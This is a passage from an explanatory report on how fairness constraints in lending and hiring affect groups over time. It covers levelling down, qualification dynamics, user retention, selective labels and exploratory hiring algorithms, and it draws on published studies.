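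Liu and colleagues prove that a bank that underestimates a group's scores will select too few of its members. This holds with or without demographic parity, and also under equal opportunity if a further condition on the true positive rates is met. A constraint that raises the selection rate is then less likely to raise it too far. This is a strong argument for constraints where there is evidence that a score underrates a group. It doesn't apply where the score is merely noisy, and it becomes an argument against such constraints if the score overrates the group.

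### Levelling down

The last row of the table on group sizes shows a different kind of failure. When group B makes up more than half of the applicants, the bank achieves parity only by making group A worse off, cutting its selection rate from 80 to 20 percent. Group B gets no additional loans, and its average score rises by 10.5 points, the same as without the constraint.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down: achieving equality by making every group worse off, or by bringing better-off groups down to the level of the worst-off. They object in particular when the loss to one group does nothing for the other. (Where places are limited, as in a competition for one promotion, a loss for one group can be a gain for the other, so this objection has less force.)

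They illustrate the problem with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers can reclassify some uncertain Black patients from low to high risk, which causes some needless scans but catches more cancers. If a gap remains when the loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable, the developers can close it only by reclassifying some white patients from high to low risk, so that the system misses more of their cancers. Equal opportunity requires this last step, though Black patients gain nothing from it.

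Levelling down is common because a parity constraint doesn't specify which group's rate should change, and developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies it. Reversing uncertain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some, so the most accurate solution lowers one group's rate while raising the other's. Likewise, a bank's marginal borrower in group A has an 80 percent chance of repaying, so the bank loses nothing by refusing that person, but the borrower loses an expected gain of 30 points. The wide bands in the example hide this effect. With a smooth range of scores, a bank under parity would nearly always tighten group A's standard a little.

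Mittelstadt and colleagues found the pattern in two widely used fairness toolkits. When they ran Fairlearn's introductory example with a slightly more flexible model under three different constraints, the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the advantaged group's fell each time. The same happened with a code sample from IBM's AI Fairness 360, run on German credit data. They add that fairness reports typically give only the difference between groups, so readers can't tell whether one group's rate rose or the other's fell. They also cite work by Zietlow and colleagues on computer vision, in which most fairness methods reduced the average true positive rate of every group.

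Their remedy is to set a minimum rate for each group instead of requiring equal rates. If the bank had to approve at least 40 percent of each group, it would raise group B's rate to 40 percent and leave group A's at 80. This avoids levelling down, but a minimum set too high, such as 80 percent, would still lower group B's scores, just as parity does.

Tightening a parity constraint can even make both groups worse off, as Hu and Chen (2019) show in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*. Someone who always preferred the "fairer" classifier would therefore sometimes choose an outcome that is worse for everybody. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes research in which requiring equal impact also hurts everyone, including the protected group, because it gives firms less reason to invest in accurate models. Craig and Fryer's firms similarly stopped adapting their workplaces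 when a quota made it unprofitable to attract more applicants.

### When a fairer rule also suits the lender

In all these examples a constraint costs the bank money, at least at first. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask whether the cost persists once borrowers' scores have changed. Their lender chooses from a menu of policies. Each policy minimises

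(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness,

where the fairness weight λ runs from 0 to 1. On today's data, every policy on the menu is a genuine compromise, because the lender cannot become fairer without losing money. The researchers then apply each policy, let the loans change people's scores, and apply the same policy again to the new population. They call a policy dominated if a fairer one on the menu now does at least as well for both sides and strictly better for one.

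On average, a bank earns nothing from lending to an applicant with an 80 percent chance of repaying. If repaying raises the applicant's chance to 90 percent, the bank expects to earn 0.5 on the next loan. If the applicant defaults, the bank refuses them next time and loses nothing more. Approving this applicant is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in the next round, while refusing them is worth nothing. Approving people slightly below the break-even point is also worth more than refusing them.

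Valdrighi and colleagues prove a formal version of this under two assumptions. The first is that the fairness goal is to help the worst-off group. The second is that an applicant from that group at the lender's break-even point costs the lender less in the next round after a loan than after a refusal. Every sufficiently small fairness weight, including zero, is then dominated by a larger one. If the lender cares about profit, the second assumption holds whenever repaying a loan makes borrowers more likely to repay again.

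The comparison covers only the second round, so it can overstate the lender's gain. Suppose repaying a loan raises a person's chance of repaying the next one by 10 percentage points. A loan to someone with a 76 percent chance of repaying then loses the bank an expected 0.2 now and earns it an expected 0.23 later. A loan to someone with a 74 percent chance loses 0.3 now and earns 0.15 later. The second-round comparison favours both loans, but a bank that added up the two rounds would make only the first. The same argument applies to marginal applicants in either group, so a bank that looked ahead would lower its standards somewhat even without any concern for fairness, and the fairness weight partly makes up for the bank's failure to look ahead.

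### Raising the worst-off group or equalising the groups

Valdrighi and colleagues compare two ways of measuring unfairness. The egalitarian measure is the gap between the groups, for instance in refusal rates, and eliminating that gap gives demographic parity. The Rawlsian measure is the refusal rate of the worse-off group. Giving more weight to the Rawlsian measure never raises the standard that either group must meet. Giving more weight to the egalitarian measure never raises it for the disadvantaged group but may raise it for the advantaged group, which is called levelling down.

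The lender also loses profitable customers when it turns away good borrowers in the advantaged group. The egalitarian policy therefore pays off for the lender only if its gain on the disadvantaged group exceeds this loss. The policy may also overshoot, leaving the disadvantaged group better off than the advantaged group after scores have changed.

Simulations with the 2003 credit scores show how large the difference can be. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants, 88 percent of them white and 12 percent Black. A default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned. An applicant's credit score rose 75 points after repaying, fell 150 after defaulting, and fell 50 after being refused. Under the Rawlsian measure, the score required of white applicants stayed near 600 while the score required of Black applicants fell. When the weight on fairness was no more than about 0.2,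 the lender did better in the second round than with no fairness goal. Under the egalitarian measure, the score required of white applicants rose to 700 at a weight of about 0.4. Because most applicants were white, the lost business outweighed the gains, and the lender did best with no weight on fairness.

The researchers then varied the reward for repaying under the Rawlsian measure. Without a fairness goal, the lender's cutoff for Black applicants was about 655.

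| Points gained by repaying | Weight below which every policy is dominated | Standard for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | About 550 |

The standard for white applicants was the same in every case. The more a repaid loan improves someone's prospects, the further the lender can lower its standard before the two sides' interests conflict again. The standards are easier to interpret than the weights because the researchers rescaled both objectives before combining them.

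These results are compatible with the finding that demographic parity can lower Black borrowers' scores, because the two studies measure borrowers' interests differently. Here unfairness is a refusal rate, so a borrower who defaults counts as better served than an applicant the lender refused. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that a small fairness weight is also safe for credit scores if the lender's break-even point is above the borrower's. In their main simulation, the lender's is 83 percent and the borrower's is 67 percent, which leaves some room, but lowering the standard by 75 points may exceed it.

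Assuming that refusal lowers a score by 50 points also favours lending. If refusal leaves the score unchanged, a borrower needs more than a two-thirds chance of repaying to gain from a loan on average. If refusal lowers it by 50 points, a loan is the better option for anyone whose chance is above 44 percent. Liu and colleagues note that in reality a refused credit application may lower a score, but only slightly compared with a default. A 50-point drop would suit a case in which refusal does lasting damage. Valdrighi and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where an untreated patient deteriorates and an ineffective treatment leaves the patient no worse off. Selection then cannot harm anyone, so overshooting is impossible.

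### When accuracy improves because people are worse off

Many institutions judge a predictor by its accuracy instead of its profit. An accuracy measure also counts it as an error when a lender refuses someone who would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues show that such a measure can improve because borrowers have become less able to repay.

In a hypothetical example, a lender has 100 applicants who each have a 50 percent chance of repaying. Repaying leaves that chance unchanged, but defaulting lowers it to 10 percent. If the lender refuses them all, their chances stay the same, and if it refuses them all again the next year, it turns away 50 who would have repaid. If it lends to them all, 50 default. The next year it refuses those 50, about five of whom would have repaid, and lends again to the other 50, about 25 of whom default. It now makes about 30 errors instead of 50, so its accuracy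 has risen from 50 to 70 percent, but the group's average chance of repaying has fallen from 50 to 30 percent.

If the lender earns as much on a repaid loan as it loses on a default, it breaks even on the 50 people it still lends to and earns nothing from the 50 it refuses, so it makes no more profit than if it had refused everyone.

The same pattern appeared in the credit-score data under the assumption that scores could only fall. As the fairness weight increased, Black applicants became less likely to repay. Accuracy improved at small weights, which made the fairer policies appear better for both sides, but profit never improved. An institution that reports higher accuracy after adopting a constraint therefore needs to show that the group's qualification rate has not fallen.

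Equal opportunity can mislead in a similar way, because a refusal counts as a harm only if the person would have repaid. If being refused damages people's prospects more than defaulting does, a stricter lending standard can eventually improve a group's result on this measure. The people the lender turned away become less likely to repay, so they no longer count as wrongly refused.

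## What happens when a constraint is applied round after round?

The outcome curve in Liu and colleagues' lending model covers a single round. By the next round, applicants' scores have changed, and the bank resets its standards in response. A constraint that narrows a gap in the first round may therefore narrow it less in the second, or begin to widen it.

Alexander D'Amour, Hansa Srinivasan and colleagues at Google simulated the same lending problem over many rounds (summarised in Srinivasan 2020, *ML-fairness-gym*). Two groups started with different credit scores. One simulated bank maximised profit, and another did so subject to equal opportunity. Over 100 steps, the second bank made significantly more loans to the lower-scoring group but also left that group's average credit score further behind. Whether the constraint appears to help that group therefore depends on whether welfare is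 measured by loans or by credit scores.

The team also found that decisions can satisfy equal opportunity in every round and still violate it over all the rounds combined. Suppose a bank approves 50 percent of creditworthy applicants from each group in the first year and 90 percent from each in the second. Group A has 100 creditworthy applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, while group B has 300 and then 100. Over the two years, the bank approves 80 percent of group A's creditworthy applicants and 60 percent of group B's.

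### Four chances of being qualified next time

*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) tracks each group's qualification rate from round to round. In each round, an institution sees a noisy score for each person and sets the standards that are most profitable for that round. A person's chance of being qualified in the next round depends on whether they are qualified now and whether the institution accepts them. Each group therefore has four transition probabilities, one for each combination of qualified or unqualified and accepted or refused.

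A group is in equilibrium when as many people become qualified as cease to be:

share unqualified × chance of becoming qualified = share qualified × chance of lapsing.

At least one equilibrium exists if every transition probability lies strictly between 0 and 1 and the standards change smoothly with the qualification rates. There is exactly one if the ratio of the two chances in this equation responds weakly enough to changes in the qualification rates, as it does when acceptance and refusal have similar effects on people. Even then, the qualification rates may never settle at the equilibrium. When Zhang and colleagues simulated decisions on criminal-justice data, rates oscillated indefinitely in 29 percent of the settings in which the harsher decision made reoffending less likely.

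### Why the same constraint can narrow or widen a gap

Acceptance can make people more or less likely to be qualified later. It may give them resources or encouragement to become or stay qualified, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect. Or it may remove their need to be qualified, which they call "lack of motivation". The table gives invented probabilities for group B under each effect.

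| Group B member this round | Chance of being qualified next round, leg-up | Chance of being qualified next round, lack of motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified, refused | 20% | 20% |
| Unqualified, accepted | 40% | 10% |
| Qualified, refused | 50% | 90% |
| Qualified, accepted | 70% | 70% |

Suppose, for simplicity, that the institution can see exactly who is qualified. Without a constraint, it accepts all of them and nobody else. Group B then stays at 40 percent qualified, because of every 100 members, 28 of the 40 who are qualified remain qualified and 12 of the 60 who are not become qualified. Group A has better transition probabilities and stays at 60 percent.

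Demographic parity now requires the institution to accept 60 percent of each group. Because group B is small, the institution loses least by accepting 20 unqualified members of that group. If acceptance helps them, eight of the 20 qualify next time instead of four, and the group's qualification rate rises to 44 percent. If acceptance reduces their motivation, only two qualify, and the rate falls to 38 percent.

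In a third case, the groups would become equal without any help. Suppose half of each group is qualified. The institution can judge group A perfectly, but 40 percent of group B's members, qualified and unqualified alike, get an unclear test result. Accepting a qualified person is worth 1 to the institution and accepting an unqualified person is worth -2, so it refuses everyone with an unclear result and accepts only 30 percent of group B. Group B still keeps up with group A because its members recover well from refusal. In group B, the chance of being qualified in the next round is 90 percent for qualified people who are accepted, 40 percent for qualified people who are refused, 50 percent for unqualified people who are accepted and 30 percent for unqualified people who are refused. If the groups are the same size, demographic parity makes the institution accept half of the group B members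 with unclear results, and the groups no longer stay equal.

| Group B's qualification rate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run | Group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal groups, leg-up | 40% | 44% | 45.2% | 45.6% | 45.7% | 60% |
| Unequal groups, lack of motivation | 40% | 38% | 36.8% | 36.1% | 35% | 60% |
| Equal groups, leg-up, worse test for B | 50% | 57% | 58.7% | 59.0% | 59.1% | 50% |

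Zhang and colleagues prove general versions of these results for systems with one equilibrium. When the score means the same in both groups but their transition probabilities differ, demographic parity and equal opportunity both narrow the qualification gap under the leg-up effect and widen it under lack of motivation, but the disadvantaged group stays behind either way. When the groups would become equal without a constraint, either constraint preserves that equality if the score means the same in both groups and otherwise creates a gap. Zhang and colleagues describe creating this gap as harm, but in the last row of the table nobody is worse off, because group B has overtaken group A while group A's rate has not changed. With the opposite motivation effect, group B would have fallen behind.

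Demographic parity changed the qualification gap more than equal opportunity did, whether the constraints narrowed the gap or widened it. In one of their random simulations with the leg-up effect, the gap was 61 points without a constraint, 49 under equal opportunity and 36 under demographic parity. In one with lack of motivation, it was 18, 21 and 28 points, respectively. The gap under equal opportunity fell between the other two in all 18 settings they report for groups that differed only in their transition probabilities.

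They also studied a test on which qualified people score alike in both groups, but unqualified members of group B score lower than unqualified members of group A. Transition probabilities were the same for both groups, and acceptance made people more likely to be qualified later. Equal opportunity then always narrows the gap if a qualified person is worth enough to the institution, while demographic parity may close or reverse it. The reversals in their simulations were less than a tenth of a percentage point, and in the setting with the widest gap, demographic parity reduced it from 26 points to 0.2.

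The lack-of-motivation effect resembles Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium, in which workers respond to the standard they expect to face, so even someone who never applies may give up on qualifying. But in the lack-of-motivation model, people respond only to the decision they received, and their transition probabilities stay the same however far the standard falls.

Which effect dominates is therefore an empirical question, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that transition probabilities are extremely hard to measure. They argue that lending gives borrowers a leg-up where lenders train and support them, and cite a study of group lending in Burkina Faso. Their lending simulation started from US credit data, with repayment rates of 34 percent for Black borrowers and 76 percent for white borrowers, but they chose the transition probabilities themselves. When both groups had the same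 transition probabilities, demographic parity generally led to equal repayment rates. Equal opportunity sometimes widened the gap when refused borrowers were unlikely to remain creditworthy. The gap was larger when Black borrowers had worse transition probabilities.

### When a temporary rule has a lasting effect

In all three worked cases, group B returns to its old qualification rate once the institution drops the constraint. With the unequal groups, that rate is the only equilibrium of the unconstrained policy. The case with the worse test has another equilibrium at about 79 percent, because without a constraint the institution would accept people with unclear results if more than two thirds of group B were qualified. But demographic parity raises the group's rate only to 59 percent, so it falls back to 50. For the change to last, there must be a second equilibrium, and the constraint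 must move the group close enough to reach it. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018) allow for several equilibria in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*. In their model, the institution sees who is qualified, and the two groups respond identically to the same treatment. A group's next qualification rate depends on its present one and on how many of its qualified and unqualified members the institution accepts. They define social equality as the qualification gap shrinking to zero in the long run.

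The institution can satisfy demographic parity by refusing some qualified people in group A (under-acceptance) or by accepting some unqualified people in group B (over-acceptance). It chooses over-acceptance if group A's share of applicants, multiplied by the gain from accepting a qualified person, exceeds group B's share multiplied by the loss from accepting an unqualified one. If the gain is 1 and the loss is 4, this happens when group B makes up less than a fifth of applicants.

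Suppose the unconstrained policy has stable equilibria at qualification rates of 20 and 70 percent, with a tipping point at 40 percent. Group A starts at 70 percent and group B at 20. Under-acceptance leaves group B's treatment unchanged and cuts group A's selection rate to 20 percent, so group A's qualification rate gradually falls to 20 percent. Mouzannar and colleagues prove that under-acceptance always leads to equality in such a system, provided that qualified people are at least as likely as unqualified ones to be qualified next time and group B doesn't start exactly at a tipping point. The equality in this example comes entirely from group A's decline, and it would last after the constraint ended because 20 percent is a stable equilibrium.

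Over-acceptance raises group B's selection rate to 70 percent by accepting 50 unqualified people for every 20 qualified ones. If this helps enough of the unqualified people to carry the group past the 40 percent tipping point, the institution can drop the constraint and group B will continue to 70 percent. If it doesn't, group B stalls at a lower rate. Mouzannar and colleagues give no general condition that guarantees success, but they prove that if over-acceptance produces equality, the population ends up at least as qualified as it would be without the constraint.

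They connect this to the dispute over the mismatch hypothesis, which holds that admitting less prepared students can reduce the number who end up qualified. Both sides could be right in different settings, depending on whether over-acceptance moves the group to the better equilibrium. Coate and Loury's quota and Liu and colleagues' parity constraint were most dangerous for small minorities, because institutions complied by greatly lowering the standard for the minority. Here, the same large reduction means that a parity constraint can lift a minority only if it is small.

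Over-acceptance may even benefit the institution when the groups would have become equal anyway. Suppose the institution gains 1 from accepting a qualified person and loses 2 from accepting an unqualified one. Without a constraint, each percentage point of gap reduces its total by 1, because group B has fewer qualified people to accept. Under over-acceptance the reduction is 3, because the institution also accepts an unqualified person in place of each missing qualified one. The constraint therefore leaves the institution better off over time if it closes the gap more than three times as fast. The benefit could take a long time to arrive. Mouzannar and colleagues illustrate the slow pace of social change with US bachelor's degrees, which 13 percent of men and 8 percent of women held in 1967. Women caught up only around 2015.

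### Groups that leave

Most long-run models assume that people keep applying however the system treats them. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff points out that applicants may abandon a system they consider unfair, and that they may consider it unfair even when rates are equal between groups.

User departures alone can make a fair predictor unfair. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) simulated a classifier serving two groups. Each group started with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 more every round, and users left in proportion to the classifier's error rate for their group. At first the classifier was about equally accurate for both. Random fluctuations then left one group slightly smaller, so retraining favoured the larger group, and more users left the smaller one. After 500 rounds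 the classifier had almost no data from the smaller group and performed poorly on it.

Their simpler example shows why equality can be unstable. A service must give everyone the same number. Group A wants −1, group B wants 1, and a user's loss is the squared distance from the number they want. The share of users who stay each round is e^(−loss). The service minimises average loss, so with equal groups it picks 0, everyone's loss is 1, and 37 percent of each group stays. If group A gains a small lead, the number shifts towards −1, which keeps more of group A and drives away more of group B. Near the balanced point, each round multiplies the lead by about 1.1. Eventually the number is close to −1, and nearly all of group A stays each round, compared with only about 2 percent of group B.

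Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, add fairness constraints to a model of this kind. (Its lead author also led the study of transition probabilities.) The number of people in each group follows the rule

next round's number = this round's number × retention rate + newcomers.

Suppose that whenever a group's share of the population grows, the institution's best decision under the constraint shifts in that group's favour. If the groups are growing and their initial sizes are proportional to their numbers of newcomers, the group with the lower retention rate will then keep losing share. Zhang and colleagues show that this can happen under demographic parity, equal opportunity or a single standard for everyone. A constraint protects a group's share only if it equalises the factors that make people stay.

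If the bank from the beginning of the report holds group B to group A's standard, it satisfies equal opportunity and approves 56 percent of group A and 44 percent of group B. Suppose approved applicants return the next year, refused ones do not, and 100 newcomers join each group annually. Even if the approval rates never change, group A grows towards 227 applicants and group B towards only 179. If the bank then gives more weight to the larger group, the gap will widen. Demographic parity, with 56 percent of each group approved, would keep the groups the same size. It would not do this for a speech recogniser, because users stay if it recognises their speech correctly, so the constraint would have to equalise error rates instead.

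Hashimoto and colleagues suggest a remedy for services that do not know which groups their users belong to. They train the model to do well on the examples with the highest losses, rather than to minimise the average loss. They prove that this limits the loss of every group above a chosen minimum size, and report that it made minority users more satisfied in a test of text autocompletion.

### Gaps that arise by chance

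All the groups so far differed at the start or depended on a model that could not serve both well. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) removes both sources of inequality. Two identical groups compete for college places over many generations. The college admits qualified people first and treats equally qualified people from both groups alike, so it satisfies equalized odds in every generation. Admission gives anyone, qualified or not, the same high chance of being qualified in the next generation.

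If there are places for 30 percent of the population and 90 percent of those admitted become or stay qualified, both groups tend towards a qualification rate of 27 percent. Random variation still creates gaps between them from time to time, especially when the groups are small. With 100 people in each group and places for 10 percent of the population, the largest gap in 100 generations averaged about 10 percentage points, even though both groups tend towards a rate of only 9 percent.

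These gaps fade, but they last longer when college leads to success more reliably. With places for 30 percent and a success rate of 90 percent, a small gap shrinks by about 14 percent per generation and halves in roughly five generations. At a success rate of 98 percent, it takes about 24 generations to halve.

The result changes if the leading group's rejected members have a slightly better chance of becoming qualified, perhaps because they know more successful people. Pokharel and colleagues call this an affinity advantage. If it adds 3 percentage points to their chances, and people rejected from college would otherwise never qualify, the groups settle at qualification rates of about 35 and 20 percent. If it adds 15 points or more, the trailing group ends up with no qualified members and no places. In a richer simulation where ability varies continuously, an advantage about one-seventeenth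 the size of the average benefit from college gave the leading group around 60 percent of the places.

Equalized odds prevents none of this because it lets the college keep admitting more people from the group that is already ahead. Demographic parity would work much better in the 3-point example. The college would admit 30 percent of each group, and the groups' qualification rates would be 29 and 27 percent. But if the constraint were then lifted, group A would again get more places because of its remaining lead, and the gap would grow back to 15 points. The constraint therefore has to be permanent unless something removes the affinity advantage. Demographic parity does well here because admission benefits unqualified people as much as qualified ones, which is the strongest form of the leg-up effect.

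### Results that depend on the assumed dynamics

Creager (2019) observes that papers in this field usually propose a model of how people change in one domain, show that some standard policy leads to unfairness over time, and then offer a fairer policy. The conclusion can therefore depend on the model, as it does in *Equal Improvability* (2022). In its simulations, refused people improve their scores by an amount that depends on how far they are from the standard. When the researchers changed the formula so that refused people improved less, equal opportunity and two other criteria made the groups' score distributions less alike over time, while the paper's own criterion still brought them closer together.

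Lending simulations give similarly conflicting results on access to credit. The bank Srinivasan describes made more loans to the disadvantaged group under equal opportunity. In *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), criteria based on equal opportunity left a fifth to a quarter of each group without any loans, and the disadvantaged group's access declined throughout. *FairSense* (2025) found that long-run fairness in lending also varied with the bank's payoffs and how it chose whom to approve.

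Satisfying a fairness criterion in every round does not guarantee that groups will be equally qualified later. This holds whether a group changes because its members put in effort, are affected by the decisions they receive, or leave, and Pokharel and colleagues' model extends the finding to groups with no initial differences. There is no equally general result on whether demographic parity helps or harms a disadvantaged group. That depends on how acceptance affects the additional people selected, and on whether the institution complies by accepting more of one group or fewer of the other.

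An institution that knew how its decisions would change each group over time could plan for the long run instead of reapplying a criterion each round, but this might disadvantage early applicants. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) tested such policies on simulated lending based on US credit scores. The two groups' chances of getting a loan and of repaying it eventually settled close together, but they differed widely for the first 20 rounds. If a round is a year, some applicants would wait about half their working lives for the gaps to narrow.

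## What if the system sees outcomes only for those it selects?

An institution can plan for the long run only if it learns from its mistakes, and selective labels keep it from seeing when it has wrongly rejected someone. If a bank lends to someone who defaults, it can use that error to train its next predictor, but if it refuses someone who would have repaid, it never finds out. In hiring, this can keep a group out even if its members are as qualified as everyone else and no employer is prejudiced.

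### How a few early failures stop the learning

Suppose an employer hires from two groups, and 60 percent of people in each would do the job well. The employer doesn't know this, and it keeps hiring from a group as long as at least half of its past hires from that group have succeeded. Group B is a small minority, so the employer starts by hiring 20 people from group A and four from group B.

There is an 18 percent chance that at most one of the four succeeds. The employer then stops hiring from group B, so the group's record can't improve. Hiring can also stop later, for example if two of the four succeed and the fifth hire fails, which lowers the record to 40 percent. The employer has a 53 percent chance of eventually stopping hiring from group B. For group A the chance is 29 percent, because bad luck matters less in a larger sample. If the employer hired 100 people from group B before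 judging the group, the chance would fall to about 3 percent.

If all four hires from group B succeed, the employer overrates the group and keeps hiring from it. Further hiring corrects the overestimate, as the group's recorded success rate falls towards 60 percent. An underestimate can last forever, because an employer who stops hiring from the group sees no new outcomes that could correct it.

### A market that fails to learn

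Pooling data across employers may not solve the problem. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models a market in which firms take turns hiring one worker each and share what they learn. Firms predict a worker's skill from characteristics such as exam results. They estimate this relationship separately for each group, because the same score or recommendation letter may mean different things for different groups, although in the model the relationship is identical. Each firm hires the candidate with the highest estimated skill, and none has a reason to experiment for the benefit of later firms.

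If every firm sees one candidate from each group, firms eventually correct their mistakes. Sometimes the majority candidate is so weak that the firm hires the minority candidate despite underrating them, and the data improve. But if many majority candidates compete with a single minority candidate, one of them nearly always looks good enough to be hired instead. Firms may then never hire from the minority again, which Komiyama and Noda call perpetual underestimation.

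The imbalance need not be large. In a version of the model with one observable characteristic, Komiyama and Noda prove that the risk of perpetual underestimation hardly falls as the market grows if the number of majority candidates per opening exceeds the base-2 logarithm of the number of hires. For 1,000 hires, that means ten majority candidates per opening. Firms lose too, because the one minority candidate is the best of the 11 in one round out of 11.

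Their main remedy is a subsidy based on an upper confidence bound, which is the highest estimate of a worker's skill that the data reasonably allow. Suppose firms estimate a group A candidate's skill at 62, give or take 2, and a group B candidate's at 58, give or take 15. The upper bounds are 64 and 73. The government pays a firm a subsidy equal to the margin of error for the worker it hires, so the firm now prefers the group B candidate. Each group B hire adds data and narrows the margin of error for that group.

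This subsidy prevents perpetual underestimation, but some margin always remains, so the government never stops paying. Komiyama and Noda propose a "hybrid" version that ends the subsidy once the margin falls below a threshold. After that, ordinary variation among candidates produces enough minority hires for firms to keep learning. When the number of hires quadruples, the total cost roughly doubles under the permanent subsidy but barely grows under the hybrid version. In their simulations, the hybrid version also led to slightly better hires than the permanent subsidy, probably because firms experimented less.

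They also study the Rooney Rule, an interview quota that began in American football and requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. In their model, a firm interviews two people and learns something extra about each. Without the rule, both finalists may always come from the majority. Under the rule, a minority finalist sometimes interviews well enough to be hired despite a low initial estimate, which improves the firm's data. The rule works well only if interviews are informative. It also has a lasting drawback, because the second-best of many majority candidates is often stronger than the best of a few minority ones, and the rule denies that person an interview. In simulations of 1,000 hires, dropping the rule after the first 100 reduced this drawback and still gave fairer hiring than having no rule.

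These corrections work by giving firms information. The qualification gap is zero from the start, and nobody in the model makes more effort or becomes more skilled. The selection gap closes because firms learn that the groups are equally qualified, and it can stay closed after the subsidy ends because firms still have the data. A temporary policy has a much better chance of working here than where the stereotype has already discouraged people from qualifying. Komiyama and Noda note that if workers chose how much to invest in their skills, underestimation would discourage the minority and make the loss worse.

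### When early discrimination corrects itself

Whether a group recovers from a bad start also depends on what employers notice. Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2026), in *Early-Career Discrimination*, model an employer with one task and two workers. Each worker is either highly productive or not, and nobody knows which. The employer thinks the worker from group A is very slightly more likely to be highly productive, so that worker gets the task first. The employer learns only about the worker doing the task.

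In some jobs, such as research or high-stakes sales, employers mainly notice rare successes. Every week without a success lowers the employer's opinion of the group A worker, until it matches that of the group B worker and the two share the task. If the group A worker initially has a 51 percent chance of being productive, the group B worker has a 50 percent chance, and a productive worker has one big success a year on average, the group A worker's head start lasts about 15 days. The head start shrinks to zero as the initial difference between the groups does.

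In other jobs, such as flying a plane or guarding a prison, employers mainly notice rare failures. Every week without a failure *raises* the employer's opinion of the group A worker, who therefore keeps the task until something goes wrong. The group B worker gets a chance only if the other worker is unproductive, and only after a failure reveals it. As the difference between the groups shrinks to zero, the ratio of B's expected lifetime earnings to A's approaches

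(1 − p) × λ ÷ (λ + r),

where p is the chance that a worker is productive, λ is the rate at which an unproductive worker fails, and r is the rate at which people discount future earnings. If p is 50 percent, failures come once a year on average and the discount rate is 5 percent, the group B worker earns 48 percent as much. Even if the employer could spot an unproductive worker at once, the figure would rise only to 50 percent. Where a job produces both successes and failures, the outcome depends on which kind of signal arrives faster.

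Bardhi and colleagues find that flexible wages do not solve the problem, because workers in both groups would accept lower pay for a chance to prove themselves. Scarcer jobs make the inequality worse. A pass-or-fail interview helps only a little, because the group B worker goes first only if they pass and the group A worker fails, which happens at most a quarter of the time even if the interview is almost perfectly accurate. A finely graded test can help more. Hiding group membership from the employer would equalise the workers' prospects at almost no cost, because the groups are almost equally productive.

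As evidence, Bardhi and colleagues cite research showing that the earnings gap between Black and white Americans grows with experience, and an observation that racial gaps in pay and employment are large in low-skill occupations and absent in high-skill ones. Their model could explain the occupational pattern if low-skill jobs mainly reveal failures, but they suggest this rather than measure it. Lending also reveals failures, since a borrower looks safer with each month that passes without a default. But the spiral requires scarcity, and a bank with enough money for every creditworthy applicant has no reason to make group B wait.

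### Choosing interviewees in order to learn

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested the value of exploration using records of 88,666 applications to a large US company between January 2016 and April 2019. The jobs were in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95 percent of applicants based on their résumés, and one interview in ten led to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13 percent of applicants but less than 5 percent of hires.

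The researchers trained two algorithms, neither with a diversity target, on applications from 2016 and 2017 and had them choose interviewees from the later applicants. The supervised-learning algorithm picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring algorithm ranked applicants by an upper confidence bound, so of two applicants with the same predicted chance, it ranked the one with the less certain prediction higher. Both updated their predictions as new outcomes arrived, but only the exploring algorithm took the value of learning into account when choosing.

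| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Estimated share of those chosen who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms had much higher hiring rates than the recruiters, though the exploring algorithm's rate was five percentage points lower than the supervised one's. The supervised algorithm more than halved the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic, while the exploring one more than doubled it. In an extension, Li and colleagues found that exploration also made the algorithm better at detecting simulated changes in applicants' quality over time.

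The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates, because the company never interviewed most of the applicants the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues dealt with these selective labels in three ways. First, they looked only at applicants the company did interview. Those with high algorithmic scores were much more likely to get and accept an offer, whereas a measure of the recruiters' preferences barely predicted this. They then estimated outcomes for the other applicants from interviewed people with similar résumés, which produced the figures in the table. This method would mislead if recruiters had picked people for good reasons that the data did not record. Finally, they checked for this by comparing strict and lenient recruiters, to whom the company had assigned applicants at random. Applicants who got past strict recruiters did no better than those who got past lenient ones, so the recruiters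 did not seem to have useful information that was missing from the data.

The study still leaves some doubt about what would happen in practice. The algorithms could learn from an applicant they chose only if recruiters had also interviewed that person. The study also measures "quality" by whether the company made an offer and the applicant accepted it, so any bias among the company's interviewers carries over into the measure. Job performance ratings, available for a small number of hires, gave some support to the algorithms' choices.

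Without data on race, ethnicity and gender, the exploring algorithm still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did. It also chose better candidates than a supervised algorithm with quotas for each group. A quota sets how many people from a group get an interview, whereas exploration also steers interviews towards the individuals the company has most to learn about.

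### What more information cannot correct

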